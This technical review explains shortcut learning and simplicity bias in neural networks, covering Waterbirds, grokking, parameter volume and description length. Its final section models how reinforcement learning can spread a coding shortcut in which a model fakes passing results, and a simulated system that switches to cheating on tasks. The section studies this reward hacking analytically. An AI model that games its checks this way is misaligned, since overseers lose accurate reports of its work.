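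For nonlinear networks, Lim and colleagues relied on measurements. In a small convolutional network, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues depended on the background in bird photographs and on a small patch added to the corner of digit images. In a larger network, labels based on the shortcut matched the top patterns better than the true labels did. This comparison is weaker evidence because Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by hand after looking at the network's predictions.

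### One simple feature against many complex ones

In the worked example, the easy feature was the larger one. Features of the same size can also differ in the complexity of the rule the network needs to use them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* measures this complexity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary between the two classes. For a "linear" feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one cut-off separates them. For a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands along the line, so five bands need four cut-offs and seven need six.

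A slab feature is slow to learn because different examples' effects on its weight cancel out at the start of training. In the three-band version, negative examples are in the middle and positive ones are at both ends. A larger weight on the feature helps with the positive examples at one end and hurts equally with those at the other. With a linear feature, the same change in weight helps with all the examples. Shah and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear feature, one three-band slab feature and many features of pure noise. They proved that the network soon classifies almost perfectly, while its weights on the slab feature have hardly moved from their random starting values.

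They then tested several kinds of network on data with 50 features. To find out which features a network used, they scrambled a feature by replacing its value in each example with a value from another example. This keeps the range of values the same but breaks the connection with the label. As in their test with 249 complex features, only scrambling the simple feature hurt performance. Scrambling all the slab features barely changed even the networks' confidence in their answers.

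The networks could learn the slab features. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature and trained the same networks on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy. They had therefore neglected the slab features because the easier feature was present, as the starvation account predicts.

The result also held for images. Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to small photographs, so that every 0 sat above a car and every 1 above a truck. Four standard image classifiers learned to use only the digit. Scrambling the photographs made no difference, although one of the classifiers distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

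In these tests the simple feature was as reliable as the complex ones. To see whether networks would prefer it even when it was less reliable, Shah and colleagues made 10% of the linear feature's values uninformative, which limited a rule based on it to 95% accuracy. Each seven-band slab feature still predicted the label perfectly. The networks still relied only on the linear feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Tuning the step size, weight decay and other settings did not fix this.

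The shortcut scored lower than the intended solution here, and the errors it left could have led the networks to learn the slab features. But the networks apparently removed most of these errors by memorising the cases that the linear feature got wrong, since they were 98% to nearly 100% accurate on their training examples.

The preference for simple features persisted with four common kinds of nonlinear unit and three optimisers. Two standard ways of making classifiers more reliable also failed to remove it. An ensemble combines the answers of several independently trained networks, which can cancel out mistakes that differ between them, but all of these networks had ignored the same complex features, so the ensemble did too. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to make it fail, made the networks somewhat more robust by having them combine several simple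 features when more than one was present, but they still ignored the complex ones.

Relying on one feature also made the networks fragile. A rule that used all 50 features would be hard to fool, because an attacker would have to change many of them at once. Shah and colleagues found small alterations that changed the networks' answers on most inputs, and over 99% of each alteration fell on the simplest feature.

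### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a model can extract and use it. Their artificial data have a core feature, which indicates the right label in 90% of examples, and a shortcut feature, which does so in at most 90%. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its values, in some tests by 64.

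When both features carry information, the best possible classifier also uses the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared a trained network with that classifier. They gave the network 900 combinations of the two features, including many in which the features pointed to different labels, and scored how closely its answers followed each feature. A score near +1 means the network followed the shortcut, and one near −1 means it followed the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the best classifier's.

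When both features were 90% predictive, the networks preferred the more available one, the shortcut. If the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. In one such case, the bias toward the shortcut was 0.53. The bias increased with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in networks without them.

The same happened with images in which the colour of a circle was the shortcut and the colour of a square was the core feature. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, a standard image classifier relied too much on the circle's colour, even if it predicted the class less reliably than the square's colour.

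The linear models showed little bias, whereas the linear model in the worked example took 16/17 of its output from the larger feature. The results differ because the features in the worked example always point to the same label, so the data do not determine how to split the output between them. In the data that Hermann and colleagues used, two features with 90% predictivity point to different labels in roughly one example in eight. These examples leave a linear model with only one best split. Multiplying a feature by 64 doesn't change that split, because the model can divide the corresponding weight by 64.

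Suppose that the large feature in the worked example now points the wrong way 5% of the time, while the small one is still always right. The only solution with zero loss is (0, 1), which ignores the large feature. Gradient descent still learns the large feature first. After 25 steps, the large feature contributes 0.82 and the small one 0.09. Errors on the 5% of examples where the large feature is wrong then correct this slowly, and the small feature doesn't outweigh the large one in those examples until about step 330.

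A nonlinear network can handle those 5% in other ways, such as memorising them. This could be why nonlinear networks keep a bias that linear ones lose, and it would fit the training accuracies Shah and colleagues found, but neither group tested this directly.

Hermann and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, based on several approximations, about very wide two-layer networks. It predicts a bias towards the more available of two equally predictive features in networks with ReLU units, the standard nonlinear units that turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. It predicts no such bias in linear networks. But the argument measures bias by how the shape of the learned function changes when a feature is rescaled. In the linear case, it allows the network to learn only one pattern, so the measure is always zero and would miss the 16-to-1 split in the worked example.

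### Can a different network prefer the harder feature?

Hermann and colleagues describe shortcut bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, found that the bias depends on which nonlinear function the units use. They used a second training process to design this function instead of choosing a standard one such as ReLU. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed function, and an outer loop then adjusted the function to improve the network's accuracy on separate validation images. The process then repeated with a new network.

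Teney and colleagues tested this on images that joined a digit to a photograph, this time with ten classes. In training, both halves indicated the class. A network with ReLU units relied on the digit, and when only the photograph indicated the class, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. They then designed one activation function using validation images in which only the photograph indicated the class, and another using images in which only the digit did. Each function shifted the network's reliance towards the corresponding half, although the training images were the same.

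Shah and colleagues found no such effect when they compared four common functions, but the functions in the newer study could take almost any shape, including irregular ones that nobody would normally choose. The result fits other evidence that standard networks often compute simple functions even before training, when their parameters are random.

Changing the function did not remove the problem. Accuracy on the photographs remained below that of a network trained on images in which only the photograph was informative. With enough training, the networks also began to return to the simple feature, so the result depended on stopping early. Teney and colleagues needed validation images that separated the two features to design the function, and anyone who has such images already knows which shortcut to look for.

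### Learned but not used

A network that ignores a feature in its answers may still have learned to detect it. Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to study reliance on backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, water or land.

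| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would be right for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. In the test images, half the birds of each kind appear on each background. Researchers report accuracy separately for the four combinations of bird and background and focus mainly on the one with the lowest accuracy, because the average hides failures in small groups. When they give an average, they usually weight the groups by their share of the training images.

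Sagawa and colleagues started with a network pretrained on ImageNet. After one pass through the Waterbirds training images, its accuracy was 93.8% on average but only 6.7% on its worst group, close to what the background rule would score. After 300 passes, average accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy had risen to 60.0%. By then the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had almost no error left to learn from.

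Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds images to test whether availability caused this. They kept the bird 99% predictive and changed how easy the background was to use. Networks relied more on the bird when it was larger, when parts of the background were missing, or when the background had no colour. Since the backgrounds were no less predictive in those versions, predictivity alone cannot explain the networks' choice.

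A network's final layer weights and combines the features that earlier layers have extracted. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds in the normal way, then replaced only its final layer with one trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from all four groups. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while the average fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The earlier layers did not change, so they must already have extracted enough information about the birds. The original network neglected that information mostly because its final layer gave it too little weight.

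Another test supports this. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its matching background. Its worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test images was only 38.4%. When they tested it on the same birds against plain grey, it reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

These networks had all trained first on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have had useful bird features before they saw Waterbirds. To check whether networks could learn the harder feature without this help, Kirichenko and colleagues trained new ones on images made by joining two pictures. The top half was a 0 or a 1. The bottom half was a harder digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck, and it always indicated the right label. When the top half also always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely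 and got every image wrong in the worst group, where the halves disagreed. Yet a new final layer could recover the harder digits and the clothing with high accuracy. When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new final layer could recover the cars and trucks as well.

Retraining only the last layer can leave a network relying mostly on the easier feature. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture more than shape. On images where the two conflict, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new final layer on images whose textures no longer indicated the object raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%, so the earlier layers also contributed to the reliance on texture.

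The joined images produced one clear exception. When the digit matched the label in every training image and the harder half was a car or truck, the new final layer could not recover the harder feature well. Shah and colleagues had used this combination, so their networks may have learned little about the photographs. When the two halves disagreed in just one training image in a hundred, the new final layer could recover the harder feature well.

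## Why is the simple solution so often the right one, and when is it not?

The tendency toward simple solutions that leads networks to rely on backgrounds also helps them get new examples right. A network with far more parameters than training examples could memorise every example and give arbitrary answers to everything else, yet large networks usually do well on held-out data. One explanation is that simple rules fill much more of the space of possible parameters than complex rules, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. This helps when the pattern in the data is simple.

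### How random parameters favour simple rules

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the journal version of their study of seven-bit strings, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the parameter space different rules fill. A rule gives a yes or a no for each of the 128 strings, so it can be written as a list of 128 ones and zeros, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such lists. The researchers set the parameters of an untrained ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. They measured a rule's complexity, K, by how much a standard compression method shortens its list. A list that alternates between 0 and 1 becomes much shorter, while a list of 128 coin tosses hardly shrinks at all.

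Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a rule's probability, so a rule with a complexity of K bits had a probability about proportional to 2^(−K). But complex rules are more numerous, because K bits can spell out 2^K descriptions. There are about a thousand 10-bit rules and about 10³⁰ 100-bit rules. Each 10-bit rule is about 10²⁷ times as likely as each 100-bit rule, so random parameters produce the two kinds about equally often. A learner that gave every rule the same probability would almost always pick one close to the maximum complexity.

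Training data then rule out most candidate rules. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of the strings fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, a rule that is wrong on a tenth of the strings fits them all about 1 time in 850, and a rule that is wrong on half of the strings does so about 1 time in 2 × 10¹⁹.

Suppose the true rule has a complexity of 20 bits. If each level of complexity gets one unit of probability, the true rule has 2^(−20) units, and all the unrelated rules together have about 128. Only one in 2⁶⁴ of the unrelated rules fits the examples, so those that fit have about 2^(−57) units in total. The true rule is now about 10¹¹ times as likely as all of them combined. The only other likely rules differ from it on a few strings, so they are nearly right.

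### What happens when the bias is weaker

Most networks are biased toward simple solutions to a similar degree, which makes it hard to show that this bias, and not some other property, is why they do well on new data. Mingard and colleagues varied the bias by using tanh units, which squash large inputs towards −1 or 1, and raising the standard deviation of the network's random parameters from 1 to 8. The rules it computed with random parameters then became much more complex.

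Even the weakened network was strongly biased toward simple rules by one measure, since the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule. But that bias was too weak to offset the growing number of complex rules. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of rules but divides each rule's probability by only 2^0.8, the total probability at each level of complexity grows by about 15% per bit, or about a millionfold over 100 bits.

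The researchers trained each version from 1,000 random starting settings until it made no errors on 64 of the strings. When the true rule was simple, the version with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on the other 64 strings than the standard version did. It typically learned a rule more complex than the true one, while the standard version's most common rule was simpler. When the true rule was very complex, both versions did badly. No learner can beat any other when averaged over all possible rules, so a bias towards simplicity helps only because the rules that people want networks to learn are mostly simple.

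Changing the random parameters also changes where gradient descent starts, which could affect the result in other ways. To check, Mingard and colleagues used only untrained random networks to predict the outcome of training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks at that level by the chance that the best rules at that level would fit the training data. The predictions matched the main differences between the two trained versions, which is good evidence that the bias was present before training.

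The researchers also tested networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, where a larger spread of starting parameters again led to more mistakes on new images. The difference narrowed when they corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the pattern more complex. These datasets are too large for the full calculation, so the results are consistent with the explanation but don't test it as closely.

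Researchers disagree about how much parameter volume alone explains what gradient descent finds. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that a region of good parameters that is twice as wide in each of N directions has 2^N times the volume. It cites experiments in which networks trained on deliberately wrong labels ended up in much smaller regions. A more direct test is to draw random parameters, without gradient descent, until a network fits the data. Scherlis and Belrose describe work in which such networks did about as well on new examples as trained ones on very simple tasks, but other experiments found that they did poorly.

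Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trace the disagreement to the amount of training data. They estimated how training and test accuracy vary together across the parameter space of binary networks, whose parameters each take one of two values. Gradient-based learning did better than random sampling, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. So gradient descent seems to add a useful bias of its own when there is little data.

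### Colour before orientation

The same argument can predict which shortcut a network will take. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks to sort images of simple objects into three classes. The objects varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation, and any one of these four cues was enough to classify every training image correctly. The researchers then tested the networks on images in which the cues indicated different classes.

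The researchers tried three kinds of network, each from ten random starting points, and colour was by far the most used cue in all of them. Two kinds followed colour almost perfectly and did no better than chance when scored on any other cue. The third also followed scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in decreasing order. When colour was no longer informative, scale became the most used cue.

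The researchers estimated each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest network of one type that could learn to classify the training images by that cue with less than 1% error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 parameters could not fully learn orientation. This ranking matches the order in which the networks used the cues.

The researchers also tested how much of the parameter space each cue fills. They took a network that relied on one cue, shifted its parameters in a random direction and retrained it on the ambiguous images. A network that relied on colour returned to colour even after a large shift. Networks that relied on other cues moved towards colour, and larger shifts moved them further towards it. By this measure, colour had the largest region and orientation the smallest, but shape ranked above scale, the reverse of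 their order in the other tests. Region size therefore explains which cues rank first and last better than it explains the order of the cues in between.

A cue can be simple and still be inappropriate. When Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age were equally informative, the networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. None of the three fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably used some other cue as well.

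*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simplicity can count against a rule. Object recognition took millions of years to evolve and engineers have struggled with it for decades, so it probably has no trivial solution. If a very simple rule scores well on such a problem, it is more likely to be a shortcut. The paper suggests using a deliberately small network to detect shortcuts. If the network does well on a hard task, the dataset probably contains one.

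### Simple for which network?

What counts as simple depends on the network. A person can describe an object's colour or its orientation with a single number, but Scimeca and colleagues' networks needed more than 200 times as many parameters for orientation as for colour. Similarly, a single line of code can check whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, but this rule is notoriously hard for standard networks to learn because changing any one bit reverses the answer.

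Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, showed that the simplicity bias can almost disappear. They sampled random networks on seven-bit strings, as in the experiments on parameter volume, but varied the type of unit, the depth and the spread of the parameters. In one extreme case, every rule that gives opposite answers to opposite strings became equally likely. They also proved that a weak form of the bias holds for all the very wide networks they analysed, so the dispute is partly about how strong the bias must be to matter.

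The networks that people normally use are not at that extreme. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found a form of simplicity bias in common architectures even with random weights, so gradient descent cannot be its only source. Scimeca and colleagues measured complexity with one type of network, but the resulting order also held in the two other types they trained. The claim that networks find simple solutions is therefore testable if someone measures simplicity for a relevant kind of network before seeing what it learns.

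### Grokking

A solution's parameter volume is a poor guide to when a network will reach it. A network can reach one solution quickly and replace it with another much later. This happens in grokking, which Power and colleagues discovered in small networks learning arithmetic. A common task is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon gets all the training sums right but almost all the others wrong. Much later, although its training accuracy has hardly changed, it starts to get the other sums right too.

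Varma and colleagues explain this with two circuits, meaning internal mechanisms that produce the network's answers. A memorising circuit stores the training sums, and a generalising circuit uses a method that works for every sum. Earlier research had found that this method uses trigonometry, in effect turning each number into an angle and adding the angles.

Training minimises the loss

L = L_fit + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

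where L_fit measures how well the network fits the training labels and α sets the strength of weight decay. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and L_fit keeps falling as the correct answer's logit rises above the others. Raising it takes larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm.

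Suppose the memorising circuit needs a norm of 30 to reach a certain logit, while the generalising circuit needs only 20. The penalty is then 450α for the first and 200α for the second. Gradient descent can lower the loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one, even though the network already gets every training sum right.

This account requires three conditions: both circuits must fit the training data but only one can work on new data, that circuit must be more efficient, and it must be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested whether these conditions are enough in a simulation where two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits and gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each table counted. With all three conditions met, the simulation grokked. When they made the generalising table less efficient, it never took over. When they made both tables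 equally quick to learn, the test loss fell at the same time as the training loss.

The solution that is easiest to learn therefore differs from the one that is easiest to maintain. Somebody who stopped training early would conclude that the network had only memorised its data, because it learned to add later in training.

### The critical dataset size

A memorising circuit has to store more for every new training example, so it should need a larger norm as the dataset grows. A generalising circuit already handles new examples, so its norm should not need to change. Varma and colleagues inferred that the two must be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Below that size, memorising is more efficient, so we would not expect the network to grok.

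"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" measured memorising and generalising circuits separately to test how dataset size affects their efficiency. A more efficient circuit produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm. Networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, needed a larger norm for the same logits as the dataset grew. Networks that relied almost entirely on the generalising circuit needed about the same norm at every dataset size. Results varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising circuits were more efficient than generalising ones.

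The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported before. If a network that has learned to add continues training on a much smaller set of sums, memorising becomes the more efficient solution again, so the network should lose its ability to add. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all the sums, then continued training them on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero.

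The threshold did not change with the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicted, because α multiplies both circuits' penalties equally. This is strong evidence for the account. The networks had already found the right solution, so they cannot have lost it because it was hard to find.

Near the critical size, both circuits might also contribute to the output, so that test accuracy would rise late and only to a middling level. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. Their theory allowed for it but did not require it. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six clearly ended in this state, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time, some for millions of passes through the data, before they generalised fully. The researchers suspect that several of the six would have done the same with more training.

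### When does memorising come first?

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, explain the delay in grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. They trained small language-model-style networks on modular division and measured how many epochs, or passes through the training data, the networks needed to get unseen examples right. To time memorisation separately, they trained the same networks on random labels that took the same number of bits to store.

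In Song and Ye's experiments, networks well above the size needed to memorise the training set still generalised without the delay that defines grokking, because they memorised slowly. Song and Ye estimate that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so storing half of the table for division modulo 113, about 43,000 bits, takes about 55,000 parameters. The fitted formula gives roughly 3,000 epochs of memorising for a network with 110,000 parameters, but only 37 for one with 550,000.

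Networks began to grok consistently near the size at which memorising became as fast as generalising, although the two sizes differed by a systematic offset. Song and Ye also predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for moduli above about 168. At 197 and 199, the two larger moduli they report, none of the sizes they tried produced a delay in all ten runs. Memorising is therefore not always faster to learn than generalising, even for the same task.

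*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that the amount of data affects the delay more than the size of the network does. In small networks learning modular arithmetic, the time to grok was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the dataset size, so 41% more data halved it. Doubling the network's width cut the time by a factor of only 1.2, though this estimate is based on three widths. The inverse-square relationship probably fails near the critical dataset size, where Varma and colleagues describe a much steeper rise in the delay.

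### Does grokking need weight decay?

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that training with very weak weight decay has two phases. The parameters first move almost as they would without weight decay, until the loss stops falling. Then, after a time inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay, they drift along the set of equally good solutions towards a smaller norm. Musat proves a similar result for the limit of very small steps and very weak weight decay.

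The theorem by Boursier and colleagues does not imply that a solution with a smaller norm will do better on new data. It also assumes that the parameters would stay bounded without weight decay, which excludes classifiers that separate their training data perfectly, including the networks that learn modular addition. The two-phase picture is plausible but unproven for those classifiers.

Grokking can also happen without weight decay, although more slowly. Varma and colleagues regard this as the main gap in their account and suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) cites experiments in which generalisation also came late when regularisation favoured parameters with many zeros or other simple structure, rather than a small norm.

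Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model whose delay has a different cause and doesn't require weight decay. One feature always indicates the label but has a very small scale, ε. The other features are pure noise of ordinary size. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, the model quickly fits most of the labels using chance correlations in the noise. It learns the real feature at a rate proportional to ε, so a feature one-tenth the size takes about ten times as long to learn.

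Weight decay favours the intended solution only if that solution has a smaller parameter norm than the alternatives. In this model, the real feature is so small that it needs large parameters to affect the output, so strong weight decay prevents the intended solution. The feature's final contribution is 1 − λ/(εq), or zero if that number is negative, where λ is the strength of weight decay, ε is the size of the feature, and q is the share of the variation in the labels that the noise features cannot fit. Here q is about 0.1. With λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the contribution is 0.9. With ε = 0.01 it is zero, and the model relies entirely on noise and does no better than chance on new examples.

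In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) say that their experiments refute explanations of grokking based on weight decay and shrinking norms. They trained a network to add modulo 113 until it grokked, then trained a second network to add modulo 107, partly by having it imitate the first network's output probabilities, a technique called distillation. The second network learned quickly from only 20% of the sums, even without weight decay and while its parameter norm was rising. Without distillation, it did not learn from the same 20%.

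This shows that a network can generalise without a falling norm. It is weaker evidence against the efficiency account, because imitating a network that can already add provides information that the training labels do not. Distillation may make the generalising circuit quick to learn. When Singh and colleagues trained the network without distillation, using 30% of the sums, it grokked only with weight decay.

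Singh and colleagues also describe their 20% experiment as below the critical dataset size. But 20% of the sums modulo 107 is about 2,290. Varma and colleagues used only 1,500 to 2,050, which was already somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. Singh and colleagues stopped training after 30,000 steps, so their networks may have needed more training time rather than more data.

### How many examples justify a longer rule?

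Dataset size also determines the winner when rules compete on description length, as in the cow example. Marty and colleagues write the total as

total bits = bits to state the rule + N × excess bits per example

where N is the number of training examples. The excess is how many more bits it takes to record a label with the help of this rule than with the best possible predictor.

Suppose there are three possible rules for classifying animals in photographs. A shortcut based on the background takes 100 bits to state and has an excess of 0.30 bits per example. A robust rule based on the animal's shape takes 1,000 bits and has an excess of 0.05. A third rule identifies the camera or location of each photograph and uses the mix of animals found there. It takes 10,000 bits, but its excess is only 0.01.

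| Training examples | Background shortcut, total bits | Robust rule, total bits | Location rule, total bits | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 10,010 | shortcut |
| 3,600 | 1,180 | 1,180 | 10,036 | tie |
| 50,000 | 15,100 | 3,500 | 10,500 | robust rule |
| 225,000 | 67,600 | 12,250 | 12,250 | tie |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | 20,000 | location rule |

The robust rule takes 900 more bits to state than the shortcut and saves 0.25 bits per example, so it gives the shorter total description after 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples. The location rule takes another 9,000 bits to state and saves another 0.04 bits per example, so it takes over after 225,000. Between these two sizes, the simplest adequate description is also the one that would work in a new place. A learner with fewer than 3,600 examples has too little data to justify the robust rule, while more than 225,000 examples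 justify the location rule, a complex shortcut that scores higher.

The range depends on how good the shortcut is. If the shortcut's excess were 0.10 bits instead of 0.30, the robust rule would overtake it at 18,000 examples. If the excess were below 0.054, the robust rule would never be the shortest, because the location rule would overtake the shortcut first.

### Testing the prediction on coloured digits

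Marty and colleagues tested the account on handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as below 5 or not. Each image came from one of two artificial environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the other the colours were reversed. The researchers could also add a pattern of pixels along the right edge, drawn from a different collection in each environment. A network that memorised the patterns could identify an image's environment and then infer the label from the colour.

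In one setup, three-quarters of the images came from the same environment and the edge patterns were absent. Colour then indicated the right label 75% of the time, so recording the labels given the colours still took about 0.81 bits per example. The digit always indicated the right label. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on the digit when trained on more.

In the other setup, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers made the digit disagree with 15% of the labels and gave each environment 50 edge patterns. The networks relied on the digit most at intermediate dataset sizes. With more images, they switched to the edge patterns. This improved their score, but the patterns would fail in a new environment.

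The researchers predicted these switches by measuring each feature separately. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the extra bits needed to record new labels before the network had learned that feature. A feature that a network learns from a few hundred examples gets a short description, and one that takes many thousands gets a long one. Across many versions of the task, the predicted dataset sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed sizes. Networks switched to digits at smaller dataset sizes when colour was less reliable, and switched to edge patterns at larger sizes when there were more patterns.

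The impressive correlation shows that one can measure how hard each feature is to learn on its own and predict from that which one a network will rely on when several are available. It does not show that networks find short descriptions in any absolute sense. The method measures a rule's length by how many examples the same kind of network needs to learn it, so a different network could rank the rules differently. Marty and colleagues tested only small networks and simple images, with features that they could separate cleanly. The networks also shifted gradually from one feature to another, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

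Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining works partly by reducing the number of bits needed to state complex rules, because the network has already learned some of what those rules need. In the worked example, if pretraining shortened the robust rule from 1,000 bits to 300, that rule would replace the background shortcut after 800 examples instead of 3,600. But pretraining might also make it easier to recognise a location. If it also halved the length of the location rule to 5,000 bits, that rule would take over after 117,500 examples instead of 225,000.

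## What is cheap for a system that learns by trial and error?

When a network is trained on labelled photographs, gradient descent can compute how to adjust it to make the correct label more likely, even if the network has never given that label. Reinforcement learning has no such labels and can strengthen only what the system tries. Evolution has the same limitation, because selection can act only on variants that mutation has produced. For both, a solution is expensive if it is rare among the attempts.

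### How a behaviour spreads

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action or answer, and a rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Suppose the attempts fall into a few kinds of behaviour. Behaviour i makes up a share pᵢ of the attempts and earns an average reward rᵢ. The replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory, describes how the shares change:

rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

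where r̄ is the average reward over all attempts. The difference rᵢ − r̄ is the behaviour's advantage. A behaviour spreads while it earns more than the average, and it spreads faster the more common it already is. A behaviour with a share of zero stays at zero.

In the coding example, the model fakes a passing result in 2% of attempts and solves the problem properly in 0.1%. All other attempts earn no reward. The table shows what happens if both solutions earn a reward of 1, and what happens if the shortcut earns only 0.9.

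| Time | Shortcut, equal rewards | Intended solution, equal rewards | Shortcut, if it earns 0.9 | Intended solution, if the shortcut earns 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 72.5% | 3.6% | 61.5% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 4.8% | 87.6% | 11.9% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 73.0% | 27.0% |
| 30 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 60 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 95.3% |

With equal rewards, the two behaviours have the same advantage, so the shortcut stays 20 times as common as the intended solution while the failures disappear. It ends up as 20/21 of all attempts, or about 95%, only because it started out more common.

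If the shortcut earns 0.9, the objective ranks the two solutions correctly. The shortcut still reaches half of all attempts by about time 4.4, because almost all of its early competitors earn nothing. It peaks at 88% around time 9, and the intended solution catches up only at about time 30. This is ln(20)/0.1, the natural logarithm of the shortcut's 20-fold head start divided by the difference in reward. If the difference were 0.01, the intended solution would catch up at about time 300.

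The same formula applies when the shortcut scores higher. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting point shapes its later training, simulated a system that could do 80% of its tasks properly but could cheat on all of them. When cheating was rare enough at the start, the system first learned to do the tasks properly and later switched to cheating. Under the replicator equation, if proper attempts start out 20 times as common as cheating, cheating catches up at time ln(20)/0.2, or about 15. Making cheating a thousand times rarer at the start would delay this only to about time 50.

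### Why policy gradients widen the gap

Language models usually learn from rewards by a policy gradient, which adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward. In the simplest case, each behaviour has one score, its logit, and the softmax function makes its share of attempts proportional to e raised to that score. If every step changed each logit in proportion to the behaviour's advantage, the shares would follow the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) describes an algorithm that updates the logits this way. An ordinary policy gradient multiplies the advantage by the behaviour's current share before changing the logit. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for learning in games, lists the absence of this weighting as a practical benefit of the replicator version.

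The weighting increases the advantage that common behaviours already have. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that if two behaviours both earn the top reward, the one that starts out more common keeps extending its lead. In the example with equal rewards, the shortcut is about 130 times as common as the intended solution by the time it makes up half of all attempts, compared with 20 times under the replicator equation.

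They also prove that every behaviour earning less than the top reward eventually dies out, including a shortcut that earns 0.9, but this can take extremely long. With the same starting shares, the shortcut reaches half of all attempts at about time 32 under a policy gradient. The intended solution first shrinks to about one attempt in 23,000, and it matches the shortcut's share only at about time 250,000.

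These figures assume each step uses the exact average over everything the system might do, but real training estimates that average from a limited number of attempts. GRPO, a common method for language models, makes a group of attempts at the same problem and compares their rewards. If all of them earn the same reward, the group has no effect on the model. In a group of 16 attempts, the shortcut has a 28% chance of occurring at least once, while the intended solution has a 1.6% chance. With 64 attempts, the chances are 73% and 6%. If training has reduced the intended solution to one attempt in 23,000, that solution may never occur again before training stops.

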